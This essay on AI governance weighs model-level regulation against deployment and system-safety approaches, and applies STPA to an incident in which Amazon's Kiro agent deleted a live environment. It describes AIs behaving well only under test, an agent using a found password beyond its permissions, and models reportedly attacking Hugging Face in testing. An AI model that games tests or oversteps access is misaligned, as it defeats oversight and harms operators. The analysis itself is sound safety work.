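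However, the developer is also missing information. Anderljung and colleagues concede that the harmfulness of what a model does "may depend almost entirely on context" that no one can see during development. A model that writes persuasive text can be used for a company's internal newsletter or a disinformation campaign. They add that understanding a model's capabilities is not enough, and that regulation must keep track of how those capabilities interact with institutions and incentives. Cullen O'Keefe, one of the paper's lead authors, has since replied to critics who argue that safety depends on deployment, but he and his coauthors had already accepted much of that argument in the 2023 paper.

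The concession matters more for some risks than for others. Without knowing who will use a model, a developer can learn a lot about whether it could help someone make a nerve agent, but much less about whether nurses on a night shift will accept a wrong triage rating. The case for regulating models is therefore much stronger for rare, severe misuse than for everyday errors, and the state laws' narrow definition of catastrophic risk roughly matches this distinction.

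Williams and colleagues observe that a company with a model's weights may be better able to find and reduce the risks of its own changes than one that fine-tunes through an API. Two claims that can justify regulating the model are therefore strongest for different kinds of model. The claim that downstream companies can do little about a model's risks is most convincing for closed models, while the claim that release is irreversible is most convincing for open ones.

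### Dangers before release

Ordinary product regulation assumes that most harm happens after a product reaches the public. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, argues that this assumption fails for advanced AI. He describes a common proposal in which a company builds an AI, evaluates it, and either releases it or sends it back for more work. He gives two reasons why this process will not prevent the worst outcomes.

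One argument for regulating the model is that nobody can yet reliably judge a finished AI's safety by examining or testing it. Korzekwa cites an experiment in which a researcher tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, the researcher measured the organism's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted any that had sped up. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop copying themselves during it, while their copying rate outside it kept rising. Korzekwa expects an advanced AI with goals opposed to its developers' to have a similar reason to behave well during tests.

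His other reason is that an AI can do harm while it is still in development. A capable model with internet access might copy itself, break into other computers or manipulate staff. Rules that apply only once someone sells or uses a product would come too late to prevent this.

The point about testing is also a problem for model regulation, because the companies' frameworks and the laws based on similar ideas rely heavily on tests of trained models. If an AI can learn to recognise a test, a good result is weak evidence, whether the law calls what was tested a model or a system. Korzekwa's argument supports overseeing training and continuing to monitor after release at least as much as it supports testing before release.

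The danger during development is a stronger argument for upstream rules, because there is no application or deployer to regulate yet. But many of the defences at that stage are outside the model's weights, as with OpenAI's measures for Astra, so the law would also have to cover the developer's internal systems. Korzekwa acknowledges that rules modelled on product safety may be useful alongside others.

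### Why lawmakers count training compute

A law that applies during training must identify the models it covers before anyone can test them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, explains why training compute suits this purpose. Like California's review, it notes that companies can predict the figure and outsiders can check it. It adds that compute is essential to training and that a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Capabilities would be a more direct measure, but *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that developers generally cannot measure them until training is over, and even then with difficulty.

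The same analysis describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. Each step loses some accuracy. ESM3, a biology model, took about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the EU's threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could still designate it. The three state laws don't allow such a designation below 10^26 operations. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, would probably have covered ESM3, because it set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

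Compute thresholds also become outdated as algorithms improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites an estimate that better algorithms for language models are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, in about two and a half years a developer could use 10^25 operations to match a model that takes 10^26 today. The United States had similar trouble in the 1990s with export controls that defined a supercomputer by its speed. Ordinary computers kept reaching that speed, and officials had to revise the definition repeatedly.

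Computation used after training is harder to fit into a threshold based on training compute. Ansari describes a hypothetical model trained with 10^24 operations that matches one trained with 10^26 by making repeated attempts or reasoning for longer on each question. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) doubts that the AI Act's phrase about compute "used for training" can cover this without considerable stretching. Developers may also change their accounting to stay under a threshold, which Toner and Fist compare to splitting large cash payments to avoid the US reporting limit of $10,000.

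These faults are serious in a measure of danger but less serious in a first filter. If the threshold catches a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary testing, while a dangerous model below it may escape scrutiny. That risk is a strong reason to let regulators designate models below the threshold, as EU law does, but a weaker reason to drop compute, unless companies could use another measure to determine before training that the law will apply. A compute trigger can also bring duties that reach beyond the model, such as the state laws' rules on internal use.

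### Recent defenders

Defenders of regulating models in 2025 and 2026 still mostly use compute to decide which models to examine, but they rely on other evidence to judge the danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, stays closest to the original approach. Ansari calls it the most technically detailed defence of the EU's threshold, but adds that it deals only with training and leaves enforcement during use unresolved. Ansari considers thresholds necessary but not sufficient.

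Sara Hooker, a co-author of the 2023 paper, has moved further away from its position. In an essay on compute thresholds, Hooker (2024) questioned whether any particular amount of compute marks a change in a model's risk. This may not be a complete change of mind, since the 2023 paper's co-authors did not necessarily agree with all of it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants stronger rules than current state laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposes that outside experts test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model's release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk.

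Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers. His proposal is close to the product-safety approach that Korzekwa criticised, although Amodei adds duties to protect the weights and report incidents. For "downstream applications" he worries more that regulation will slow progress than that it will miss risks. His example is the approval of new drugs, so it is unclear whether he would say the same of a triage tool. Amodei runs a company that the rules would cover, and the 2023 paper had co-authors at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. Three of its authors, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, wrote in a summary that suspicion of industry bias was "healthy".

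Williams and colleagues rely least on compute, which is only one of several criteria they consider for deciding whom to regulate. Their case rests mainly on the number of downstream companies and how little those companies can see or control. They expect the law will have to make original developers reduce the risks of later modification. If some downstream companies can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level, they would consider direct duties for those companies too, such as testing the modified model or reporting incidents. Their proposal covers firms that fine-tune a model or build a scaffold around it, but not a hospital that uses a model as sold.

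## The case that safety depends on deployment

The case for regulating models is strongest for severe misuse, such as a model helping someone make a weapon. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor challenged even this case in a March 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. They argued that safety depends largely on where and how people use a model, so nobody can answer most safety questions by examining the model alone.

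### Why a model cannot recognise misuse

Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster emails people to trick them into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click a link, and an honest colleague could send exactly the same words. The harm comes from the web page behind the link, which a model asked to write the email has no access to.

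The argument has five steps:

1. Whether a piece of text causes harm often depends on what someone does with it.
2. The model usually doesn't know this, and a user with bad intentions can hide it.
3. Without that information, the model cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so it has to grant both or refuse both.
4. Refusing both would block a great deal of legitimate work. To be sure of never helping a phisher, a model would have to stop writing emails.
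5. The main defences against misuse therefore have to be outside the model.

None of this relies on jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to break its own rules. Narayanan and Kapoor thought developers might be able to fix those. Their phisher needs no trick, because nothing in the model's rules forbids a persuasive email. They argued that disinformation doesn't need one either, because even a model that refused to write anything false could summarise true news stories, and a propagandist could add the misleading context afterwards. They cited research in which true but misleading posts did 50 times as much as false ones to increase vaccine hesitancy.

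The essay makes a few exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse images. It originally included intimate images made without a person's consent. A reader objected that a model has no way to check whether the person consented, and the authors agreed. They added, however, that refusing to make any nude images is an acceptable loss, unlike refusing to write any emails. The model lacks the relevant context equally in both cases, and the only difference is how much users lose from a blanket refusal. How widely the argument applies therefore depends mostly on step 4, and the answer there varies with the kind of misuse.

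Step 2 also has a gap, because someone else can sometimes supply the information the model lacks. Narayanan and Kapoor note that when pupils cheat, a model has no information about whether a question is homework. In the Turkish school trial, the researchers had that information, and their tutoring instructions removed most of the harm. The example still favours rules on deployment, because the people who knew the setting had to act.

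### The four recommendations

Narayanan and Kapoor first recommended putting most defences against misuse where attackers use a model's output. For example, email providers have scanned messages and blocked known malicious links for about two decades, and this works whether a person or a model wrote the email.

They also wanted developers and policymakers to judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing models and other technology. They and other researchers had found that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, but substantial risk in the creation of non-consensual intimate images. Such estimates can become outdated quickly, as OpenAI's precautions over Astra showed two years later.

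The remaining recommendations concern red teaming, in which testers play the part of an attacker. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that testers should give defenders early warning by finding out what the best models newly allow attackers to do, such as automating an entire cyberattack, from researching the victim to hiding the traces. They see little point in asking whether anyone can misuse a model, because the answer is always yes.

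They argued that outsiders should lead this work because developers have the wrong incentives. A developer that catches its model giving a dangerous answer can train the model to stop. But if a developer shows that its model is an excellent hacking tool and can't prevent that use, it must admit to releasing the model anyway. OpenAI did publicise an alarming finding about Astra, which counts somewhat against this argument, but it had not yet released the model and could still restrict it.

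AI developers would still face regulation under these recommendations. A company that runs a model on its own servers can look at hundreds of requests from one account, which reveals misuse far better than a single request does. Narayanan and Kapoor proposed requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. The state laws' reporting duties are much narrower, and a phishing campaign that emptied a few thousand bank accounts would probably not trigger them.

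Defences outside the model also shift burdens onto other people. For example, everyone now has to be more careful about trusting realistic videos. Narayanan and Kapoor thought developers had a moral duty to bear some of these burdens, but saw no legal way to make them do so.

### O'Keefe's reply

Cullen O'Keefe replied to the essay in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He thought the essay made several important points and some incorrect ones. In his view, some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting, and finding the best place takes skill and careful thought. He considered it unhelpful to make blanket statements that rule out either kind of measure.

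The two sides are partly answering different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor ask what determines whether a model's output does harm, while O'Keefe asks where someone can usefully intervene. A child-resistant cap makes a bottle of pills safer in nearly every home, even though whether the pills hurt anyone depends on who opens the bottle. Narayanan and Kapoor also said that aligning models, or training them to behave as intended, is not useless. In practice, the two sides disagree mainly about where to look first. Narayanan and Kapoor would start outside the model, and O'Keefe would decide case by case. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes safeguards both inside and outside the model, and the known limitations of those safeguards, in a report on its members' practices.

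### Phishing, weapons and disobedient agents

Phishing fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument best. A developer can train a model to refuse users who say they are committing fraud, but users can leave that out. Email filters and account monitoring will usually do more to prevent phishing. The argument gets weaker, however, as models do more of the attacker's work. An agent that researches the victim, writes the email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords has most of the information that a model asked only to write the email would lack. A well-trained model could recognise the fraud and stop. The attacker might then divide the work among several accounts or models, which is slower and less convenient.

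The arguments are more evenly balanced for weapons. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that information on creating pathogens was readily available online, and that the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing the organism without killing it or infecting oneself, and spreading it. They criticised an OpenAI study for testing only whether a model helped people find information, when it was more important to know whether AI could help them get a laboratory, reagents and equipment. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), whose authors include Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, describes similar steps from a malicious intention to a genome sequence, a living organism and its release. Governments can intervene at these steps without regulating models, for instance by monitoring certain biological materials.

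Others, including Brent and McKelvey in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), argued that AI was already making the problem worse. That year, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as "high capability" in biology and chemistry as a precaution. This does not prove that the agent could help anyone build a weapon, but it makes it harder to assume that a model adds little to a web search.

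Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that the only way to ensure that a model never helps a bioterrorist is to make it refuse all bioengineering requests. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tests an alternative, which is to filter dangerous biology out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Because the model lacks the knowledge, it doesn't have to guess what a user intends. The filtering did not damage unrelated abilities, and the safeguard is meant to survive tampering after the weights are public. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool.

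AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition*, a company newsletter, describes a related method developed with Anthropic. It trains a model to keep dangerous knowledge in separate compartments, which a developer can remove. Both methods would also make the model less useful to legitimate researchers in the field, though far less so than a refusal to discuss any bioengineering. O'Keefe's argument holds here, since a change to the model can remove part of the danger with a modest loss of usefulness. But the result with search tools means someone must also control what the system can look up.

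In the third case, an agent acts against its user's wishes. Suppose a company asks its coding agent to fix a slow web page. The agent lacks permission to change the server, so it uses an employee's password it found in a file. The user is not hiding a bad purpose, and the agent has enough information to see that it should stop, so the argument about missing context does not apply. Narayanan and Kapoor did not claim that it would, since their essay is mainly about misuse by people. The fault is largely in how the model pursues its goals, which can affect every product built on it. This fault can also cause harm before release, as Korzekwa warned. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #78* that in July 2026, during internal testing at OpenAI, the company's models attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

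The software around a model still limits what it can do. *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, a blog essay, gives the example of a system that can only output "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". It is safe in that use however clever the model is and whatever it is "thinking". But a coding agent limited to two outputs would be useless. A company can deny its agent access to the live servers, but it has to depend on the model's behaviour wherever the agent does have access. O'Keefe is right that training matters in this case. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to build defences outside the model is also sound here, although their main argument for it doesn't apply.

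### The abstraction traps

Researchers had made a similar argument about simpler algorithms years before. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) criticised attempts to make machine learning fair by adjusting only the data and the model. Computer scientists routinely use abstraction, which means ignoring details to make a problem manageable. But the paper argues that fairness is a property of social and legal systems, such as criminal justice, and that looking for it in the software alone ignores too much. It names five "traps" that result from this mistake, two of which are closely relevant to rules for AI models.

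The framing trap is a failure to model everything that determines whether the outcome is fair. The paper's example is a tool that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date. Its designer may guarantee that racial disparities will stay below some level if courts use certain cut-off scores. But judges decide who goes to jail, and they do not follow the scores consistently.

Suppose the tool recommends detaining 20 out of every 100 defendants in each of two groups. Judges follow those recommendations, but in the first group they also detain another 10 out of every 100 whom the tool would have released. The detention rates are now 30% and 20%, a difference that a test of the tool alone could not have revealed.

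The portability trap is the assumption that a solution designed for one social setting will work in another. Programmers value reusable code, and the same method can predict who will commit another crime or who will be a bad employee. But an employer loses a little time if a hiring tool wrongly passes a weak applicant on to an interview, whereas a defendant may stay in jail if a court's tool wrongly rates them as dangerous. Selbst and colleagues add that even two court districts may differ too much to share a system.

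General-purpose models are designed to work in many settings, so both traps are relevant to a developer who tests one model for use in schools, hospitals and software companies. The traps matter less for the worst risks, because instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous in any setting.

Every law also has to leave something out. *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025), which draws partly on system safety engineering, points out that large organisations could not function without abstraction. A data scientist and a caseworker in an employment office, for example, need a simplified account of each other's work. Problems arise when the simplification omits something important. In the paper's example, a tender for a recommender system for public employment services, omissions in the specification caused problems at levels from the algorithm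 to the institution. By this standard, a threshold based on training compute is a reasonable simplification for a law about weapons but would be a poor one for a law about triage, where it matters how busy a nurse is.

### Resilience and the authors' present position

Narayanan and Kapoor have since broadened their argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but were still "normal" technologies, and rejects the view of AI as something like a separate species. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* in November 2026, when they announced a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL).

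Kapoor and colleagues now place themselves on a two-axis chart of how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. They think many AI company leaders take only the potential seriously and expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. They think some of the industry's strongest critics share this view and concentrate on slowing the technology down. A third group takes only the bottlenecks seriously and tries to protect existing institutions from change. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both seriously. If AI speeds up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years, they would ask how to make the trials faster and more efficient.

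On safety, they favour a "broad portfolio of defenses", of which alignment is only one part. They call resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected part and want it to become central. The email filters in the 2024 essay are a small example of resilience. Because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they look for protections that would still work if some models were badly aligned or misused. This position is closer to O'Keefe's than the title of the 2024 essay was, since it gives work on models a definite role.

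The frontier AI laws contribute only a little to resilience. They can help the public learn about dangerous capabilities, but email providers, hospitals and public health agencies have to do most of the work to prepare. That is a good reason to spend more on those institutions, but it does not show that the laws on models caused their neglect or that repealing those laws would help.

Resilience also takes time to build, so the argument depends partly on how fast AI improves. Kapoor and colleagues expect rapid progress, but they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. If agents close that gap quickly, dangerous capabilities could arrive before institutions have adapted, and controls on models would be more useful, even if they only delayed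 those capabilities. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, therefore stresses the urgency of governance and technical work on alignment.

Mark Neely, who advises businesses, responded directly to the November piece in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* (2026). He agrees that approval chains, procurement rules and professional norms now hold organisations back more than the limits of AI's capabilities do. He considers the objection that organisations which redesign themselves quickly may break controls they later wish they had kept. He answers that the tools will arrive anyway, so leaders should work out which controls exist for a good reason and which are only habit. For example, a hospital's rule that a nurse must approve each triage rating could be either, depending on how often nurses catch the tool's mistakes.

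## The case from system-safety engineering

Engineers working on aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors learned long before the debate about AI models that a system can be dangerous even when each of its parts passes its tests. This experience gave rise to the discipline of system safety, which treats safety as a property of a whole system, including the people and organisations that run it. Narayanan and Kapoor reached a similar conclusion about AI, but safety engineers also have a procedure for finding what could go wrong in a particular system and deciding who must prevent it.

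### Reliable parts in unsafe systems

A part is reliable if it meets its specification. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes several accidents in which every part did. In one, the Mars Polar Lander's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded, but nobody had put this in the software's requirements. One of these signals triggered the shutdown while the spacecraft was still 40 metres up. Testing the software more thoroughly against its requirements would not have helped, because they were incomplete.

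In another case, a car rental company in Washington State installed devices to stop thieves by disabling any car that moved with its engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ships' movement set off the devices, and the ferry system came to a standstill until tow trucks could remove the cars. The devices worked as intended, but in a setting their designers had not considered.

An unreliable part may also be fairly harmless. A triage tool that crashes every day may not hurt anyone if nurses notice at once and use their own judgement. A tool that never crashes but consistently ranks one kind of patient too low could do far more damage.

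The difference between reliability and safety is especially important for software. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, points out that software doesn't wear out like a valve. It usually causes losses by doing exactly what its developers intended in circumstances where that is dangerous. Language models fit this description only partly, because their developers do not write out the behaviour line by line and a model can make mistakes that nobody intended. A coding agent can therefore be both unreliable and badly matched to its setting.

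### Safety as a problem of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats an accident as a loss of control. In this model, every system has limits it must stay within, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor, and accidents happen when nothing enforces those limits adequately. Older methods mostly treat an accident as a chain of failures, which engineers try to break with backups and barriers.

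The basic unit of the model is a loop in which a controller (a person, a program or an organisation) acts on some process and receives feedback about the result. The controller chooses its actions using a "process model", its current picture of the process. That picture may be wrong because feedback is false, late or missing, and a controller with a correct picture may still choose badly. Managers and regulators are controllers too, so the same analysis covers both a faulty sensor and a bad staffing decision.

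Leveson applies the model to a 2014 explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, which reacted with the catalyst pellets inside and produced gas. An automatic protection system then closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas, but this also trapped the gas in the reactor. The pressure rose too fast for the relief valves, and the reactor exploded even though the protective devices had worked as designed.

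Everyone at the plant had believed that the catalyst could not react with ethylbenzene, because tests had once shown that it did not. The catalyst's composition later changed, but nobody repeated the tests. The operators had no training in starting up the reactor. They added heat because they thought it was warming too slowly, partly because their instruments did not show how quickly the temperature was rising. An investigation that blamed only operator error would have missed most of these causes.

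### STPA applied to a coding agent

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a method for using this model before an accident happens. A December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, provides an example. The Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a live system that customers used to examine their cloud costs. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service ran, and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon says AI was not the cause. Its full postmortem is internal, so the analysis below uses a simplified, partly imaginary agent that maintains a similar service.

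**Losses and hazards.** The analysts first ask the people with a stake in the system which losses they consider unacceptable. For the online service, these might be customers losing access or permanently losing data. A hazard is a state of the system that the designers can control and that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions. A nuclear plant releasing radioactive material is a hazard, for example, but the wind is not, because the plant's designers cannot control it. One hazard for the online service is having no working environment to run in.

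"The agent makes a mistake" would be a poor choice of hazard because it names one possible cause and could lead the analysts to overlook others. The analysts then turn each hazard into a constraint, such as "the live service must always have a working environment." They can add that if the service loses its environment, staff must find out and restore it within, say, ten minutes.

Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what. Managers decide who may use the agent and for which jobs. Engineers give it tasks and approve its plans. The agent sends commands to the live environment, and an access-control system determines which commands go through. Logs, error messages and approval requests travel back up. Leveson and Thomas stress that the diagram does not assume anyone will obey. It can still expose obvious gaps, such as an engineer who is responsible for stopping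 dangerous commands but never receives a request to approve them.

The analysts look for unsafe control actions by asking how each command or decision could lead to a hazard. There are four possibilities: someone fails to give a necessary command, gives a command when it is dangerous, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops a continuing command too soon or too late.

| Command or decision | Not given | Given when dangerous | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
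|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes an environment | An attacker has broken in, but the environment keeps running | Customers are using it and there is no replacement | The agent deletes the old environment before the new one works | Not applicable to a single command |
| Agent rebuilds an environment | The service stays down after a deletion | The agent overwrites good data with an old copy | Rebuilding starts before anyone has saved the data | The agent stops before every part works |
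| Engineer lets the agent act without asking | An urgent repair waits for approval | The agent has access to the live service | Permission starts before anyone has tested the agent on a copy | Permission continues after the task is over |

Whether a command is dangerous depends on the context. Deleting a test environment is routine, but the same command sent to the live service may cause an outage. Testing whether a model can use the delete command correctly would therefore not show whether the command is safe.

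**Causal scenarios.** Finally, the analysts work out why each unsafe action might happen. Thomas (2024) traces a lander crash in this way, from a false signal to a wrong picture of the situation to a dangerous command. The agent might delete a live environment for several reasons:

- It has the wrong picture. The live and test environments have similar names, and nothing in the tools' output shows which one customers are using.
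- It has the right picture but chooses badly, because it treats deletion as the quickest repair and gives too little weight to the interruption.
- The engineer's account has more permissions than anyone realised, so the agent can act without asking.
- The company requires a second person to review changes that engineers make by hand, but nobody has decided whether this rule covers the agent.

Analysts also consider safe commands that do not have the intended effect. For example, the agent may correctly order a rebuild but then find that the backup is incomplete. Each scenario suggests a different remedy, and only the agent's tendency to choose badly is mainly for whoever trains the model to fix.

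There is some evidence that STPA finds problems other methods miss. Leveson describes a comparison at a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, a team of experts analysed it using HAZOP, an older method that checks for deviations such as "no flow" in a pipe. The team recommended 436 actions but missed a valve problem that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. After the fire, a second team, less than half as large, used STPA and identified the causes without being told the fire had happened. This is only one plant, and Leveson, who has an interest in the result, acknowledges that good comparisons are rare. The comparison is also weak evidence of how well analysts can foresee the behaviour of a language model.

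### The dispute over Kiro

In a public statement in February 2026, Amazon blamed "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls". The company said the outage affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and that it received no customer inquiries about it. It said the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

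Employees told the newspaper that the company treated its AI tools as extensions of their users and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval, though they normally would have. One senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". The newspaper also reported an earlier incident involving another Amazon AI tool, though Amazon says no second event affected AWS.

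These accounts of the December outage are mostly compatible. In its statement, Amazon did not deny that Kiro chose to delete the environment, and the employees did not deny that the permissions were too broad. Without those permissions, Kiro's choice would probably have done no harm. But an engineer with the same permissions might have chosen a less destructive fix, so Kiro's judgement may still have mattered even though a person could have caused the same outage. There is too little evidence to say how much the permissions and Kiro's judgement each contributed. Amazon also has a commercial interest in Kiro, and the newspaper's sources were anonymous.

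Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, which introduced STAMP, argued that a useful model should go beyond assigning blame and help engineers learn about every factor involved. Amazon's response to the outage followed this advice better than its press statement did. The company introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which protects against mistakes by people as well as mistakes by AI agents. Testing the model before release might have revealed a tendency to delete and rebuild things, but could not have revealed one engineer's misconfigured account.

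A separate episode in Amazon's retail business raised the same issue in March 2026. Amazon said an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It still described the cause as "unrelated to AI" and said its systems had let a user error have a broader impact than it should have. According to Fortune (2026), internal documents had originally named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting to discuss them.

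If a law had required companies to report only whether AI had caused an incident, Amazon could have answered no both times. Amazon would have had to list the permissions, the absent reviewer and the old wiki if the law had instead required companies to report which controls were missing or ineffective. Both incidents did far less harm than the state frontier laws cover, but the wording of the requirement would matter just as much for a serious incident.

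### Judging a model out of context

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology takes the system-safety argument furthest, calling a "safe frontier model" an oxymoron. AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), an opinion piece on the Bletchley Park summit, quotes this remark and argues that training a model to give more acceptable answers makes it more reliable but not necessarily safer, since harm comes from how the model interacts with people, other technology and its surroundings. It adds that software becomes dangerous when it is so flexible and complex that nobody understands what it should and should not do.

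The piece therefore opposes certifying or licensing frontier models, arguing that this would protect developers' secrecy without making anyone safer. It compares such schemes to the case of the Peanut Corporation of America, in which nine people died of salmonella poisoning after the chief executive ordered staff to retest contaminated peanuts until they got a negative result.

The peanut case supports making companies disclose all their test results and having outsiders check them, but it is a weak argument against testing because the tests had found the salmonella. The piece's claim that the real risks of complex models have nothing to do with their capabilities was doubtful in 2023, and it is much harder to defend now that OpenAI's models have attacked another company during internal testing. A dangerous capability makes some failures of control far more harmful, although engineers need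 to know about more than capabilities to judge a system's risk.

McDermid and colleagues at the University of York take a more moderate position. They call work on a general model's capabilities "upstream" safety, and the traditional assessment of a product where it is used "downstream" safety. An upstream team might ask whether a model can automate a cyberattack, while a downstream team starts with a possible harm, such as a syringe pump giving the wrong dose, and works back to its causes.

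Even simple machine components are difficult to assess without knowing how they will be used. The main safety standard for car electronics allows such assessments, and one of the York authors advised on one for a manufacturer's electric motor. A car might have one motor on the rear axle, one for each rear wheel, or additional motors at the front. The authors found that analysing all the possible arrangements was more complex than analysing an actual design, and a language model has vastly more possible uses than a motor.

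McDermid and colleagues still see a use for upstream work. They describe upstream safety as a tributary of downstream safety, but also as a river in its own right. Downstream engineers also rely on some parts being built to a very high standard, and they cannot analyse a system well without knowing how its parts tend to fail.

### What the law would have to ask for

On this view, a law that requires developers to test a model should also require them to say where the results apply. Makers of self-driving cars define an operational design domain, which specifies the roads, speed limits and weather a car can handle. For a coding agent, the domain might include test servers but exclude deleting anything on live ones. A company that wanted to use the agent outside that domain would have to do a new analysis. SB 53 requires developers to publish a model's intended uses, but these are much less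 specific than an operational design domain.

The law would also require a hazard analysis. Developers' frameworks usually begin with a list of dangerous capabilities, whereas STPA begins with losses and looks for any way the whole system could cause them. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found that frontier companies did not describe in detail any structured method for identifying hazards. He applied STPA to a published plan for keeping an untrustworthy AI under control and found that it could identify causes that a less systematic analysis might miss. He recommends using it to supplement capability thresholds and model tests.

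A law should also assign each control to an organisation that can operate it. Leveson's version of the control loop gives a controller responsibility, the authority to act, and accountability through feedback. These are often separated when several companies share a system. For example, a school cannot retrain the model behind its AI tutor, and a developer cannot change the permissions on a customer's servers. New York's clause on blaming other parties may help divide responsibility after an accident, but it does not require anyone to prevent one.

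Finally, someone has to watch the system in use. Leveson recommends identifying the assumptions behind a safety analysis and monitoring whether they remain true. A check for changes in the catalyst could have warned Shell before the Moerdijk explosion. A company that runs a coding agent might assume that engineers read its plans before approving them. If the usual time between a request and an approval falls from two minutes to three seconds, that assumption has probably failed, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

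Supervision also failed at Moerdijk. The Dutch authorities had limited resources and relied largely on companies to identify their own shortcomings. Inspectors came once a year, checked that the right procedures existed on paper and made a few spot checks. They either did not notice or did not react when Shell departed from its own safety system. Illinois's audits, which also check companies mainly against their own rules, could have the same weakness.

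The EU AI Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems already contain much of what the engineers want, but they probably would not cover an agent maintaining a tool for viewing cloud costs. Extending full hazard analysis to every such tool would be expensive, and the likely losses from most of them are too small to justify the expense.

### The missing context and the missing numbers

Defenders of model rules can reasonably reply that a general-purpose model has no fixed operating context. Most AI risk-management standards predate such models and assume a narrower product. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that an assessor normally starts by defining what a system is for and how people might foreseeably misuse it. With a frontier model, both depend on what others build around it. Methods for anticipating misuse are immature, and most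 organisations do not systematically list the ways it could happen.

The usual method of calculating risk is also hard to apply to AI. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace it to a 1975 study of nuclear reactors, in which analysts broke a possible disaster into smaller events, such as a pump failure, then estimated the probability of each and combined them. This works when people know in advance how the parts can fail. But AI systems operate in open-ended environments, their reasoning is opaque, and errors in their answers can be hard to detect. For some new dangers, there are no past accidents from which to estimate a rate. The EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling by developers without defining the term, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what it would be.

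Safety engineers can partly answer the second objection by doing without failure rates. Software and people never had predictable failure rates either, and STPA looks for worst cases instead of likely ones. An analyst does not need to know how often an agent deletes live environments to see that someone should have to approve such deletions. However, a regulator who receives two hundred such scenarios still has to decide which ones matter most and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking them by the losses they could cause, which helps only when the losses differ. Jackson and colleagues describe another method, which places risks in broad bands and records the assumptions behind each estimate. Using bands is more honest than inventing a precise probability, though two assessors could easily choose different bands.

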